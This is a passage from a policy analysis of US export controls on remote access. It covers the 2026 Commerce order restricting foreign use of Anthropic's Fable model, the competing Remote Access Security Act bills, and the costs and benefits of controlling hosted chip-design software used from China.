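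The government would reply that it is regulating what a model can do, such as break into a network, and not what anyone wishes to say. This is fairly convincing for working attack code, but much less so for an order that stops a Canadian from asking Fable to summarise a novel. The June letter's breadth makes it hard both to fit into the export rules and to defend as a restriction on speech. Whether a model's output counts as protected speech is a separate question, but human readers have an interest in receiving it even if the model has no rights.

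### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government before Anthropic did, filing on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion described the harm from losing Fable as "immediate, irreparable and existential", because the model had been central to its development work and competitors would not wait for it to return.

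Legion asked the court to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and IEEPA. Legion also raised the informational-materials objection.

The case had strong legal arguments but faced obstacles to getting a judgment. ECRA exempts decisions made under it from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger must instead show a more serious fault, such as that the agency acted wholly outside its statute or violated the Constitution. The government could also argue that Legion's American staff lost access to Fable because Anthropic chose to disable it for everyone. That objection doesn't apply to the Canadian developers,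 because the order covered them directly.

No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the complaint, which removed the harm an injunction would have addressed and gave the government grounds to argue that the case was moot. Legion could respond that a defendant who stops voluntarily should not escape review while free to start again. Lutnick's letter of 26 June supports that response because he expressly reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

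### What BIS told Congress

Kessler defended the order in July at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that one member asked about a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House before the letter was sent. Kessler would not confirm or deny the story, but said BIS had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When pressed on who had made the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce that tests advanced models.

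Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That fairly describes how BIS uses such letters under its end-use rules, but it does not answer the objection about section 4817, which has its own interagency process.

In the exchanges that S&P Global reports, Kessler also did not explain why answering a prompt is an export. He spoke of the "dissemination" of the model. That word fits a leak of the weights, but using it when the weights have not moved assumes the point in dispute. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

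BIS has a more regular method. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency could define the models that concern it by technical features and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. Every developer would then know whether its model was covered. The entry would not resolve the problem of remote access, however, because a customer who sends prompts to a listed model still does not receive the model.

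Commerce may be able to influence developers without winning the argument about exports. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The President had ordered agencies earlier that month to create a voluntary process for such releases, but it did not yet exist. When a congressman asked how BIS could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ...". A developer that doubts the legal theory must weigh a lawsuit of uncertain length against criminal penalties and the loss of its newest product, a choice Anthropic made within hours.

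## What a remote-access statute would change

Congress could settle the argument over logins by adding remote access to the activities that ECRA covers, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The House passed bills to do this in 2024 and January 2026, but neither has become law. A narrower bill is pending in the Senate, and in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put language on remote access to AI chips into the annual defence bill. The House's 2026 bill would let BIS control a foreigner's use of almost any American program over a network, whereas the Senate bill appears to leave out both vendor-hosted chip-design tools and chatbots.

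### The bills and their status

The *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 8152) passed the U.S. House of Representatives on 9 September 2024. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee the next day, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a successor bill, H.R. 2683, in April 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The Foreign Affairs Committee backed it 51 to 0, according to the floor debate in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives passed an amended version, the *Remote Access Security Act*, 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

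Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, a few weeks earlier with one other Republican and two Democrats. The Senate has passed neither bill, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless they become law first.

The fourth text, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), began as a bill to restrict sales of AI chips to China and other "countries of concern". Senator Jim Banks introduced it on 30 April. Under that version, BIS would have licensed only exports, reexports and transfers. Remote access appeared once, in a list of security standards for American companies that wanted an exemption to ship chips to their own foreign data centres.

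By July, Senator Jim Banks had got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Commerce would have to certify that a sale of less advanced AI chips would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties", according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The new version also shortened a ban on selling the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a report republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks.

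The defence bill then stalled in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the House passed its own version 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the House version had no comparable chip provisions, so the two chambers' leaders had to negotiate over whether to add them.

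Those talks had almost finished by 4 December, when Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed. The AI OVERWATCH Act now includes provisions backed by McCormick that aim to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Negotiators had not released the final text but expected to within days. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill and the President must sign it, although Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

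Reports differ on how strict the act has become. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them. Three days later, Eastland reported a sales ban of at least 18 months and gave no term for the remote-access provisions. In both accounts, the act's language is about chips. If Congress enacts nothing else on remote access this year, BIS will gain no new power over hosted chip-design software, and probably none over AI models.

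### The terms side by side

Each version of the Remote Access Security Act adds a definition of "remote access" to ECRA and inserts the term wherever the statute mentions exports. The definition therefore sets most of the limits on BIS's power. The April 2025 text of H.R. 2683, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), had the fewest limits, and the House added several before passing the bill.

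| Term | H.R. 8152 (2024) | H.R. 2683 as introduced | H.R. 2683 as passed | S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Those on the Commerce Control List | All items under US jurisdiction | All items under ECRA | Those on the Commerce Control List |
| Service | Any network connection | Any network connection, plus any other access that Commerce specifies | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| Users | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Those tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
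| User's location | Anywhere away from the item | Anywhere away from the item | Anywhere away from the item | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Risk | Use "may pose" a serious risk | No test | Commerce finds that use "could pose" a serious risk | Commerce finds that use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| State of mind | No test | No test | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | No test |
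| Expiry | None | None | None | After ten years |

### Which items

The House bill covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. It would cover the weights of a closed American model, whether they are software or technology, even though they have no entry on the control list.

The 2024 bill and the Senate bill cover only listed items. These include 3D991 design software, because an item counts as listed even if most customers need no licence for it. The bills do not cover a closed model whose weights are EAR99.

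BIS can close that gap itself, because it writes the list. It could bring back an entry for model weights like the one it deleted in November 2026, which would make the model a listed item. Neither bill refers to the list as of a particular date, whereas Banks's April text defines its chip-performance measures by the list "as in effect on January 1, 2026". The limit is mostly procedural, since BIS would have to describe a class of models in a published entry before controlling access to them. It did not do that when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

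A closed model has no entry on the export control list, but the advanced chips that run it do. Someone in Shenzhen who sends a prompt to a model in Virginia causes a listed chip to compute an answer. The 2024 bill covered using "the functions of the item" over any network, so BIS could have argued that a chatbot user was remotely using the chip. By the same argument, a shopper who gets recommendations from a website running on such chips would be using them too. A court might well reject that reading, though nothing in the definition clearly rules it out.

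Banks's April text was much narrower than either list-based bill. It covered AI chips for data centres and excluded ordinary processors, on which much chip-design software runs. If the final defence bill keeps that exclusion, a Chinese company could go on renting ordinary processors for simulation.

### Which service

The House bill defines remote access as access through "a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", which covers all three of NIST's cloud categories as well as private networks. An engineer in Munich who logs in to her employer's simulator in Texas would therefore have remote access to it, even though no one has sold her a cloud service.

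The House bill also covers some foreigners inside the United States, if the item they use is at a different location. At present, a Chinese engineer in California can run a controlled program in object code without causing a deemed export. The House bill would let BIS require a licence if the program were on a server in Texas, but not if it were on the engineer's computer. This difference has no obvious security reason. The Senate bill avoids it by covering only users outside the country.

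The Senate bill covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), so it seems to exclude design tools that a vendor runs for its customers (SaaS), even those listed under 3D006. It also excludes managed training platforms (PaaS) and model APIs (SaaS).

The Senate bill may reach design software in one way. Suppose a reseller installs a design tool listed under 3D006 on bare machines in Singapore and rents the machines to a Shenzhen company, which controls the operating system and everything else. The company is then using listed software through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). If the reseller instead administered the machines and offered the tool as a finished service, the bill would not apply, even though the engineers in Shenzhen would do the same work with the same program. Resellers would quickly learn to choose the second arrangement.

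The Senate's wording suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly of chips. Commerce must find that use of the item has shown a serious risk "through the use of software". That phrase makes sense for a chip, which people use by running software on it, but is awkward when the item is itself a program.

### Which users

The House bill would let BIS control remote access by any foreign person, including a bank in London or a university in Toronto. The Senate bill covers only a "foreign person of concern", which means the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies located or headquartered in those countries, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Hong Kong and Macau count as well.

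The bill covers a Chinese group's Tokyo subsidiary. It also covers an American company's Shanghai subsidiary, because that subsidiary is located in China, and anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of one of the four governments. That phrase seems to include a British accountant who lives in Beijing. It might also include a Chinese citizen who has settled in Canada, since states claim some authority over their citizens abroad. BIS would have to write a rule telling cloud providers which of these people to screen for.

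Limiting the covered users to four countries protects allies from a repeat of June 2026, when the order to Anthropic applied to foreign nationals everywhere. It also makes intermediaries harder to control. If a Singapore company with no Chinese parent rents chips and trains a model for a client in Shenzhen, the only user of the chips is the Singapore company, which is not a person of concern. The November 2026 rule addresses this case by basing its controls on whom the computing power serves. A fair argument for the House's approach is that a bill covering any foreign person would let BIS write a similar rule for remote access.

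In the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, described the bill more narrowly than its text. He said it defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from the same countries, and he spoke of access through cloud infrastructure. The Senate bill contains both limits, but the text printed with the debate contains neither. A court would start with the words the House passed, so the speech is a poor guide to BIS's power, though it suggests that at least one supporter wanted something closer to McCormick's version.

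### What Commerce must find about risk

H.R. 2683 had no risk test when Lawler introduced it. The House then added one, which requires the Secretary of Commerce to determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. This test is easy to pass because the Secretary needs to find only that a serious risk is possible, and a simulator that can help design a washing machine can usually help design a drone. The determination also concerns the item, so a single one could cover every foreign user of a program.

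In the Senate bill, the use must have "demonstrated" a serious risk. McCormick gives three kinds of example:

- training a model that substantially lowers the barrier to weapons of mass destruction, conducts automated cyberattacks or evades human control by deception;
- using tools designed primarily for offensive cyber operations, other than for network defence;
- conducting surveillance designed primarily to undermine human rights.

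The 2024 bill had similar examples but looser wording. It covered training a model that "could" do these things, accessing any hacking tools, and using a quantum computer that could enable attacks.

The bill's phrase "has demonstrated" applies to risk, which is a lower bar than harm, so BIS might be able to act before a disaster if a laboratory test showed a model breaking into networks. BIS would find it harder to meet this standard for a new use with no track record, which is when an early control would be most valuable.

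Neither bill lists chip design among its examples, but both lists begin with "such as", so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could add it. To support the addition, BIS could cite Cadence's sales of chip-design software to the National University of Defense Technology, whose supercomputers, according to BIS, support nuclear weapons work. Cadence sold installed copies, but the test concerns use of the item, so the evidence would still be relevant. Under the Senate bill, adding chip design would help only where the customer reached the software through infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

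### State of mind and who is responsible

The House bill covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", which would exclude only access that happens without any fault. It keeps the current standard for crimes, so a prosecutor would still have to prove a wilful violation, and negligence would matter for civil penalties.

It is unclear whose negligence the phrase refers to. Grammatically, the words describe the access, and the foreign person is the one who has it. A Shenzhen engineer who logs in to a simulator almost always does so on purpose, so the test would exclude hardly anything. If Congress instead meant the provider's state of mind, the test would protect a vendor deceived by a forged passport after careful checks, but not one that never asked where its customers were. BIS could settle this in its rule, but the House could have done so more easily by naming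 the provider.

The two bills also differ in what they regulate. The House bill adds "the remote access of items" by a foreign person to the activities that ECRA controls, and mentions providing access only in some of its amendments. The Senate bill adds "the provision of remote access", so it mainly controls the company that supplies the service, which is usually the only party that BIS can easily reach. Either version would spare BIS the difficulty it had in 2009 over who counts as the exporter when a customer uses a provider's machines.

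### The ten-year expiry

Under the Senate bill, BIS's authority to control remote access ends ten years after enactment, while the rest of ECRA continues. McCormick does not explain what would happen to rules already in force. Because the authority that ends is the power "to impose controls", BIS might argue that a control imposed in year nine could survive. The better reading is that the control would need continuing authority, since BIS could otherwise avoid the expiry by acting just before the deadline.

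Ten years is a long time for AI companies, so the expiry would do little to restrain a bad rule soon after enactment. The bill provides an earlier check by requiring Commerce to publish a report within a year on how the act is working, after a public roundtable with industry. The report must cover compliance costs, privacy, licensing speed, and cooperation with other countries. The House bill requires no such report.

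### Five cases

The next table shows how each text applies to a company in Shenzhen that uses American services. It assumes that Commerce has made any finding the text requires, that the closed model's weights are EAR99, and that the managed platform runs on advanced chips. "Yes" means that BIS could require a licence. The two versions of H.R. 2683 share a column because they lead to the same answers. The last column is based on published descriptions of the defence bill.

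| Use from Shenzhen | H.R. 8152 | H.R. 2683 | S. 3519 | Defence-bill language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D006 design software run by the vendor | Yes | Yes | No, it is SaaS | Probably not, it is software |
| 3D991 design software run by the vendor | Yes | Yes | No, it is SaaS | Probably not, it is software |
| API access to a closed model | Doubtful: the model is unlisted but the chips are listed | Yes | No, it is SaaS and the model is unlisted | Unclear: a prompt may not count as using the chips |
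| Fine-tuning a model on a managed platform | Yes, because the chips are listed | Yes | No, it is PaaS | Unclear: the wording on services is unpublished |
| Rented advanced chips running the user's own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in an overseas data centre |

The bill covers a form of remote access only if it meets every condition, so removing one condition may change nothing. Adding SaaS to the Senate bill would cover hosted 3D006 software but not API access to an unlisted model, at least while the model is treated as the item. Dropping the requirement that items be listed, while keeping the limit to IaaS, would cover neither. BIS could satisfy the listing requirement by adding the model to the list, but it could not widen the definition of the service, which the bill takes from NIST. Only Congress or a new NIST publication could change that definition.

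3D006 and 3D991 design software get the same answers in the table, but BIS would have much less reason to control remote access to 3D991 software. Representative Bill Huizenga stated the sponsors' principle in the January debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". A Chinese company needs a licence to download 3D006 tools, so requiring one to log in would be consistent. An ordinary Chinese customer can download 3D991 software without a licence, so requiring one to log in would push customers towards installed copies that vendors cannot shut off.

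The Remote Access Security Acts would add most to the present chip rules in the situation shown in the last row. The November 2026 rule does not cover chips that have never left the United States. Both chambers' bills would let BIS control a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia if the company logged in from abroad. Eastland says the defence-bill language deals with overseas data centres, so that language may not cover chips in the United States.

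### What BIS would still have to do

None of the Remote Access Security Acts would by itself require a licence for any login. ECRA requires the President to control the activities it lists, and the bills would add remote access to that list. But under the House and Senate texts, access counts as "remote access" only after Commerce has made its finding about risk, so there is nothing to control until then. The bill does not require a finding or set a deadline for one, although Representative Gabe Amo told the House that it "demands that the administration act".

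Under the House bill, the process for controlling hosted 3D006 software would be roughly as follows. The Secretary would first determine that foreign use of these tools could pose a serious risk. Commerce would then tell the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees about the risk, how the planned rule would address it and what the rule might cost the economy. Finally, BIS would amend the EAR to specify which users and services need a licence and how BIS would judge applications. Until that rule took effect, a vendor could lawfully serve the Shenzhen company on the same terms as today.

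BIS would also have to amend its rules on is-informed letters, because a new definition in ECRA would not extend those rules to logins. It could then act within a day to stop a company from serving foreign customers. The duty to inform Congress applies when Commerce plans "regulations". A letter to one company is arguably not a regulation, so Congress might get no advance notice of an order like the one Anthropic received.

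None of the three Remote Access Security Acts amends section 4817, on emerging technologies, which was one of the legal grounds for that order. The section would still cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so Commerce would have to base any future control of API access on the newly amended parts of the statute and make a finding about risk.

Banks's chip bill gives officials less choice. His April text orders BIS to require licences from the date of enactment and to refuse applications for the most powerful chips. If the negotiators wrote the new remote-access provisions the same way, BIS would have to act whether or not it saw a risk.

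### Adding managed platforms

IAPS considers the Senate bill too narrow, because a company that can't rent bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform (PaaS). It proposes adding PaaS to the definition of cloud infrastructure while keeping the bill limited to listed items. This would change the Senate bill's entry for fine-tuning in the table from no to yes.

The argument is persuasive for chips, because a provider that wanted to keep its Chinese customers could put a managed layer over the same hardware and so move the service into a category the bill does not cover. The customer would lose control of the operating system, but it may not need that control for training.

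The proposed wording may cover more than IAPS intends. It would include managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model". Someone who sends prompts to a finished model through an API could be said to operate it, and the chips it runs on are listed. The wording could therefore cover API access, although IAPS presents SaaS as a separate choice for Congress. A court would probably read the phrase in light of PaaS, where customers run their own applications, and limit it to models that the customer brings or trains. Congress could remove the doubt by writing "operate its own model".

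Adding PaaS would leave vendor-run design software outside the bill. Giving BIS power over that software would mean including SaaS.

### Including SaaS, and the objection to broad power

IAPS warns that a bill covering too many services risks giving the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services", but it does not think Congress must therefore exclude SaaS. Commerce has already restricted access to two AI models under powers poorly suited to the task. Legislation could specify what BIS may and may not do about hosted applications, and so reduce the temptation to stretch other laws.

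A bill that omitted SaaS without expressly excluding it might also discourage such orders. If Congress gave BIS power over IaaS alone, a company in Anthropic's position could argue that Congress had considered remote access and chosen not to go further. That is a reasonable argument in court, but an express limit in the statute would be easier to rely on for a company that receives a letter threatening criminal penalties and must quickly decide what to do.

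IAPS does not draft limits for SaaS, but the existing texts contain most of what Congress would need. Congress could cover SaaS while keeping the Senate's limits, which confine controls to listed items, users tied to the four countries and demonstrated risks. BIS could then require a licence for a Shenzhen company to use a hosted 3D006 tool if it showed that such tools had created a serious risk. It could not regulate a Toronto firm's use of a chatbot. To control a Chinese company's access to an advanced American model, BIS would first have to publish an entry describing the model, unless it persuaded a court that sending prompts amounts to using the chips. Congress would be wise to word the definition to exclude that argument.

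The House bill has almost none of these limits. If the Secretary decided that a hosted spreadsheet could pose a serious risk because weapons engineers use spreadsheets, BIS could require a licence for a school in Germany to open one. No Secretary is likely to do this, but the statute would do little to prevent it. A court would have few grounds for intervening, because ECRA exempts these decisions from the usual judicial review. The committees would receive an explanation, but the bill states that BIS does not need their approval.

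Supporters can reply that BIS already has power this broad over downloads. It could require a licence to send the same spreadsheet to Germany, but has chosen not to. Most items subject to the EAR are exported without a licence because BIS uses its authority selectively, and there is no obvious reason why it would be less sensible about remote access. Broad wording also ages better, since a bill tied to NIST's 2011 categories may fit the services of 2036 badly, even though McCormick allows for successor publications.

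That reply is strong for chip-design software. There are few vendors, and BIS has long-standing entries and a record of distinguishing between tools. The reply is weaker for AI models, where the closest precedent is the order to Anthropic, which Commerce issued without a public rule. Cutting off a service also does more immediate damage than refusing a download, because a customer who has already installed a program can keep using it. If a Secretary used the House bill as Lutnick used ECRA, the affected companies and users would have a much weaker case in court.

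## What controlling remote use of chip-design software would gain and cost

Requiring a licence to log in to American design tools would be worthwhile if it slowed Chinese chip design. Supporters can argue that it would, because designers of advanced chips need leading tools, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply most of them. If a Chinese company that cannot download a tool uses a hosted copy instead, blocking that copy would hold the company back. There is good evidence that the tools are hard to replace, but much less that Chinese companies depend on hosted versions, and they have several other ways to get the same software.

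### Can Chinese companies do without American tools?

Designing a chip takes more than 40 steps, and Reinsch and Junusova report that only the three large vendors sell software for the whole process. Smaller vendors tend to specialise in particular steps or types of chip. A 2-nanometre design may cost about $725 million, so engineers have little reason to risk an unproven program. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, quotes a Shanghai-based seller of design tools who said in 2021 that every chip-design company they had met in ten years in China used Synopsys or Cadence.

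The vendors are slowly losing market share in China. The consultancy ICwise put their combined share at 90 percent in 2021 and about 80 percent in 2023. Reinsch and Junusova also give a figure of about 70 percent, so the exact share is uncertain. Chinese suppliers' share rose from about 6 percent in 2018 to 12.5 percent in 2022.

Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, had 6 percent of the market in 2024. It says its tools support designs down to 7 nanometres, but they may not cover every step of designing a 7-nanometre chip. Richardson and Aarne found that Empyrean's complete set of tools was for 28-nanometre chips, a product Cadence had offered for thirteen years. Empyrean has likened replacing Synopsys and Cadence to asking carmakers to build rockets. Huawei says its own software can design chips at 14 nanometres and above. In 2023, Chinese tools covered about 70 percent of the categories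 a designer might need.

Chinese suppliers also spend far less on research, about $270 million a year combined. Synopsys spent $715 million in the three months to January 2026, or 30 percent of its revenue, although some of that went to products other than chip-design tools (Synopsys 2026). Experts cited by Reinsch and Junusova think China will need at least another decade to produce leading tools.

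AI could shorten that decade. On 30 September 2026 Synopsys announced that it would build GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model to automate chip design, with OpenAI. IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国 AI 实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* reports a widespread view that AI could displace conventional design software altogether. It also reports that Synopsys is exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to offer similar tools in China. *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* concludes that the United States and its allies can use design software to restrain China in the medium term. That still seems right, but the medium term may now be shorter than expected.

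### How much chip design happens on hosted tools?

The value of a login control depends on how many Chinese companies would otherwise log in. Synopsys's income statement divides revenue into time-based products, upfront products, and maintenance and service, so it does not show how much comes from hosted tools. Richardson and Aarne say design software is usually sold for download. Hosted tools therefore probably account for a minority of the work, but the share could be 2 percent or 20 percent. Cadence had about $680 million in revenue from China in 2025, so the same range would put its hosted sales there between $14 million and $136 million.

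Current use also only partly shows what a control would stop. An ordinary Shanghai design house can download 3D991 tools without a licence, so for it remote access is mostly a convenience. Remote access matters much more to a company that wants a 3D006 tool, for designing gate-all-around chips, because it needs a licence to download one. A company on the Entity List has a similar incentive to use remote access.

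Few companies are likely to want 3D006 tools. Richardson and Aarne noted that Samsung was then the only manufacturer with a working process for gate-all-around transistors, and that it was struggling to attract customers. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has since adopted these transistors for its 2-nanometre process, so more companies now design chips with them. But each design costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so they are still a small group of rich companies.

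Some Chinese companies may not want to use a hosted tool at all, and those that most worry US officials are probably the most reluctant. They would have to put their most valuable designs on an American company's server and risk losing access overnight. After the 2025 letters, a Chinese company would be rash to start a multi-year project on those terms.

The known cases of evasion involve purchases. In September 2020 a subsidiary of CETC, a Chinese defence conglomerate, bought an American circuit-design system through a distributor in Hong Kong, according to Kharon's *Chinese Military Firms Powered by US Semiconductor Chip Design Technology*. Reinsch and Junusova report that Norinco, a weapons manufacturer, bought design software through intermediaries in places such as Singapore and the British Virgin Islands. None of their examples of Chinese chip designers evading the controls involves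 a hosted tool. This is weak evidence that hosting is unimportant, because a company that can easily buy a copy doesn't need to use a hosted one. If BIS stopped more of these purchases, restricted companies would have more reason to try hosted tools.

### Other routes to the same software

Controlling remote access would not affect copies of the software that Chinese companies already have. Reinsch and Junusova report that Huawei bought many ten-year licences for tools that can design chips down to 7 nanometres. If it bought them shortly before the US sanctions of 2019, some will work until about 2029. Huawei can't get updates or technical support for these tools, which matters more with each new manufacturing process.

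Unlicensed copies are another way to get the software. Pirates can forge licence keys, make one computer impersonate another that has a valid licence, or alter the program so that it skips the licence check. An industry committee once estimated that 30 to 40 percent of all use of design software worldwide relied on pirated licences. That estimate is old and includes simple tools that are easy to crack, and the committee had an interest in the problem.

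Piracy is harder for advanced chips, because the frequent updates to a factory's design kit check the customer's software licence. Richardson and Aarne estimate that pirates without a company's resources cannot design chips more advanced than 28 nanometres. A company as large as Huawei might be able to, but would risk lawsuits in its foreign markets. The check also works only if the factory cares about piracy, as TSMC does. A Chinese factory under US sanctions may care less.

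A restricted company can also pay another company to design its chips. VeriSilicon, a Shanghai company that designs chips for others, is a partner of both Cadence and Synopsys. Kharon found Huawei and the telecommunications company ZTE among the customers VeriSilicon disclosed in 2020, and says VeriSilicon has revealed little about its customers since. This does not show that VeriSilicon broke any rule. But if such a firm logs in under its own name, the software vendor may never learn whose chip the firm is designing.

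Foreign subsidiaries create a similar problem. Suppose a Chinese group lawfully installs a 3D006 tool at its subsidiary in Japan, and its engineers in Shenzhen use the tool over the group's private network. No vendor or cloud company is providing them a service. A statute covering any network connection would apply to this arrangement, but BIS would have trouble discovering it.

### Would losing access slow Chinese chip design?

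Chinese companies have kept designing advanced chips since the 3D006 control took effect in October 2022. Huawei released 7-nanometre chips in 2023. According to Wccftech's *US Decision to Ban the Sale of Chip Design Equipment to China*, Xiaomi announced its XRING 01 processor around the time BIS sent its 2025 letters. TSMC makes that chip on a 3-nanometre process with an older type of transistor, so Xiaomi did not need a gate-all-around tool to design it.

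These chips show how much advanced design 3D006 does not cover. They are not evidence that the control failed, since it was never meant to stop them.

Some evidence suggests that wider restrictions have an effect. Synopsys told investors in September 2025 that new export restrictions had "disrupted design starts in China", according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *新思科技 (SNPS) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. GigaDevice, a Chinese chip designer, warned in a June 2025 filing that reduced access to key software could harm its design work. Both companies were describing a sudden loss of updates and downloads across the whole market, which would be far more disruptive than losing hosted access to a few tools.

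Longer-term effects are hard to isolate. The restrictions on ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 are often cited as evidence of how powerful design-software controls can be, but Richardson and Aarne doubt this because the United States had always imposed such controls alongside restrictions on hardware. In 2019, for example, Huawei also lost access to American processors and TSMC's manufacturing services. Their objection is persuasive for 2019, since a company that cannot get its chips made gains little from the best design software.

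*Cutting off Our Nose to Spite Our Face*, a study of US policy on Huawei, was more confident in the software controls. It expected Huawei to suffer severely from the worldwide lack of legal alternatives to American design tools, but thought manufacturers could replace American factory equipment comparatively soon. Huawei's later 7-nanometre chips are evidence against the software prediction, though the company may have designed them with American tools it had already bought.

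BIS can also stop some of these chips more directly. Under the November 2026 rule, factories and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, as Holland & Knight explain. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* says that TSMC held back several shipments to Chinese and other customers while it reviewed their compliance. If a Shenzhen company designs a gate-all-around AI chip and needs TSMC or Samsung to make it, BIS can intervene at the factory whatever software the company used, even a pirated copy.

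A control on remote use would therefore add most where the factory rule is weakest. It could stop the design of a gate-all-around satellite chip that might not be powerful enough to count as a restricted AI chip. It could also stop Chinese engineers from preparing designs for gate-all-around factories that China may build later. These benefits are much narrower than slowing Chinese chip design as a whole.

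### What the vendors would lose

Cadence's revenue in China was $680 million in 2025, according to OpenCapital's *China — Revenue*, and $189 million in the first quarter of 2026. Cadence (2026) expects total revenue of about $6.4 billion in 2026, an increase of 21 percent, which implies about $5.3 billion in 2025. China therefore accounted for roughly 13 percent of Cadence's revenue in 2025.

MarketBeat reports that China provided 9 percent of Cadence's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 18 percent in the third, after BIS had withdrawn that year's letters. Revenue from China doubled from $121 million to $245 million. Most customers seem to have postponed their spending rather than cancelled it, but they might behave differently if they expected a restriction to last.

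Synopsys (2026) expects revenue of about $9.7 billion in its current financial year. If it earned the same share in China as Cadence, its revenue there would be about $1.25 billion. The two companies' revenues in China are the most they could lose, because they include installed software and other products that a control on remote use would not cover.

Losing all this revenue would also reduce research. At the 30 percent of revenue that Synopsys spends on research, every $680 million in sales funds about $200 million of it. The cut could be deeper, because selling one more copy of a program costs little, so most of the lost revenue would be lost profit. But Cadence expects its revenue to grow by about $1.1 billion in 2026, more than its entire Chinese business. It could probably lose that business and keep its technical lead, at least for some years.

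The greater danger is that the money would go to Chinese competitors. The Chinese market for design software was worth $1.69 billion in 2023, and 80 percent of that is about $1.35 billion. If Chinese suppliers took over all those sales and spent 30 percent of the revenue on research, they would add about $400 million a year to their present research spending of $270 million. They could not take over the sales quickly, because their tools do not yet cover every step. But Futurum's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration* reports that Synopsys's managers already see customers moving to local alternatives where export restrictions apply.

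*Backfire* (2025), by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues that export controls accelerated Huawei's innovation while hurting American firms. Reinsch and Junusova make a similar argument about design software. Their paper had funding from Applied Materials, Onto Innovation and the ESD Alliance, which all have commercial interests in the chip industry, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

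China would have pursued its own tools even without export controls. It was funding Empyrean and other design firms by the late 1990s, and its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 named design software as a priority. Progress has been slower than Beijing wanted. The government aimed for Chinese suppliers to have 22 percent of the home market by 2025, while forecasters expected 14 percent. Controls have probably given Chinese customers a stronger reason to buy local tools, but those tools are still not good enough to replace American ones.

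China could also retaliate. Its leverage over rare earths helped to end the 2025 letters, though the control on 3D006 tools remained in force. After BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. A login requirement for every design tool would affect thousands of Chinese companies, giving Beijing more reason to respond than if the requirement covered only a few advanced tools. BIS might then have to trade the requirement away, as it did the letters.

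### Does hosting make control easier?

Some analysts want vendors to move design software to the cloud because it would help enforce export controls. On a hosted service, a vendor can notice several companies sharing an account, or heavy use from China by a customer that claims to be elsewhere. If a ban on hosted use drove those customers to old or pirated copies, the United States would lose this information and the ability to cut them off.

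The argument works well for ordinary 3D991 tools. A vendor keeps more control by hosting the tool, and the United States gives up nothing because most Chinese customers could lawfully install the software anyway.

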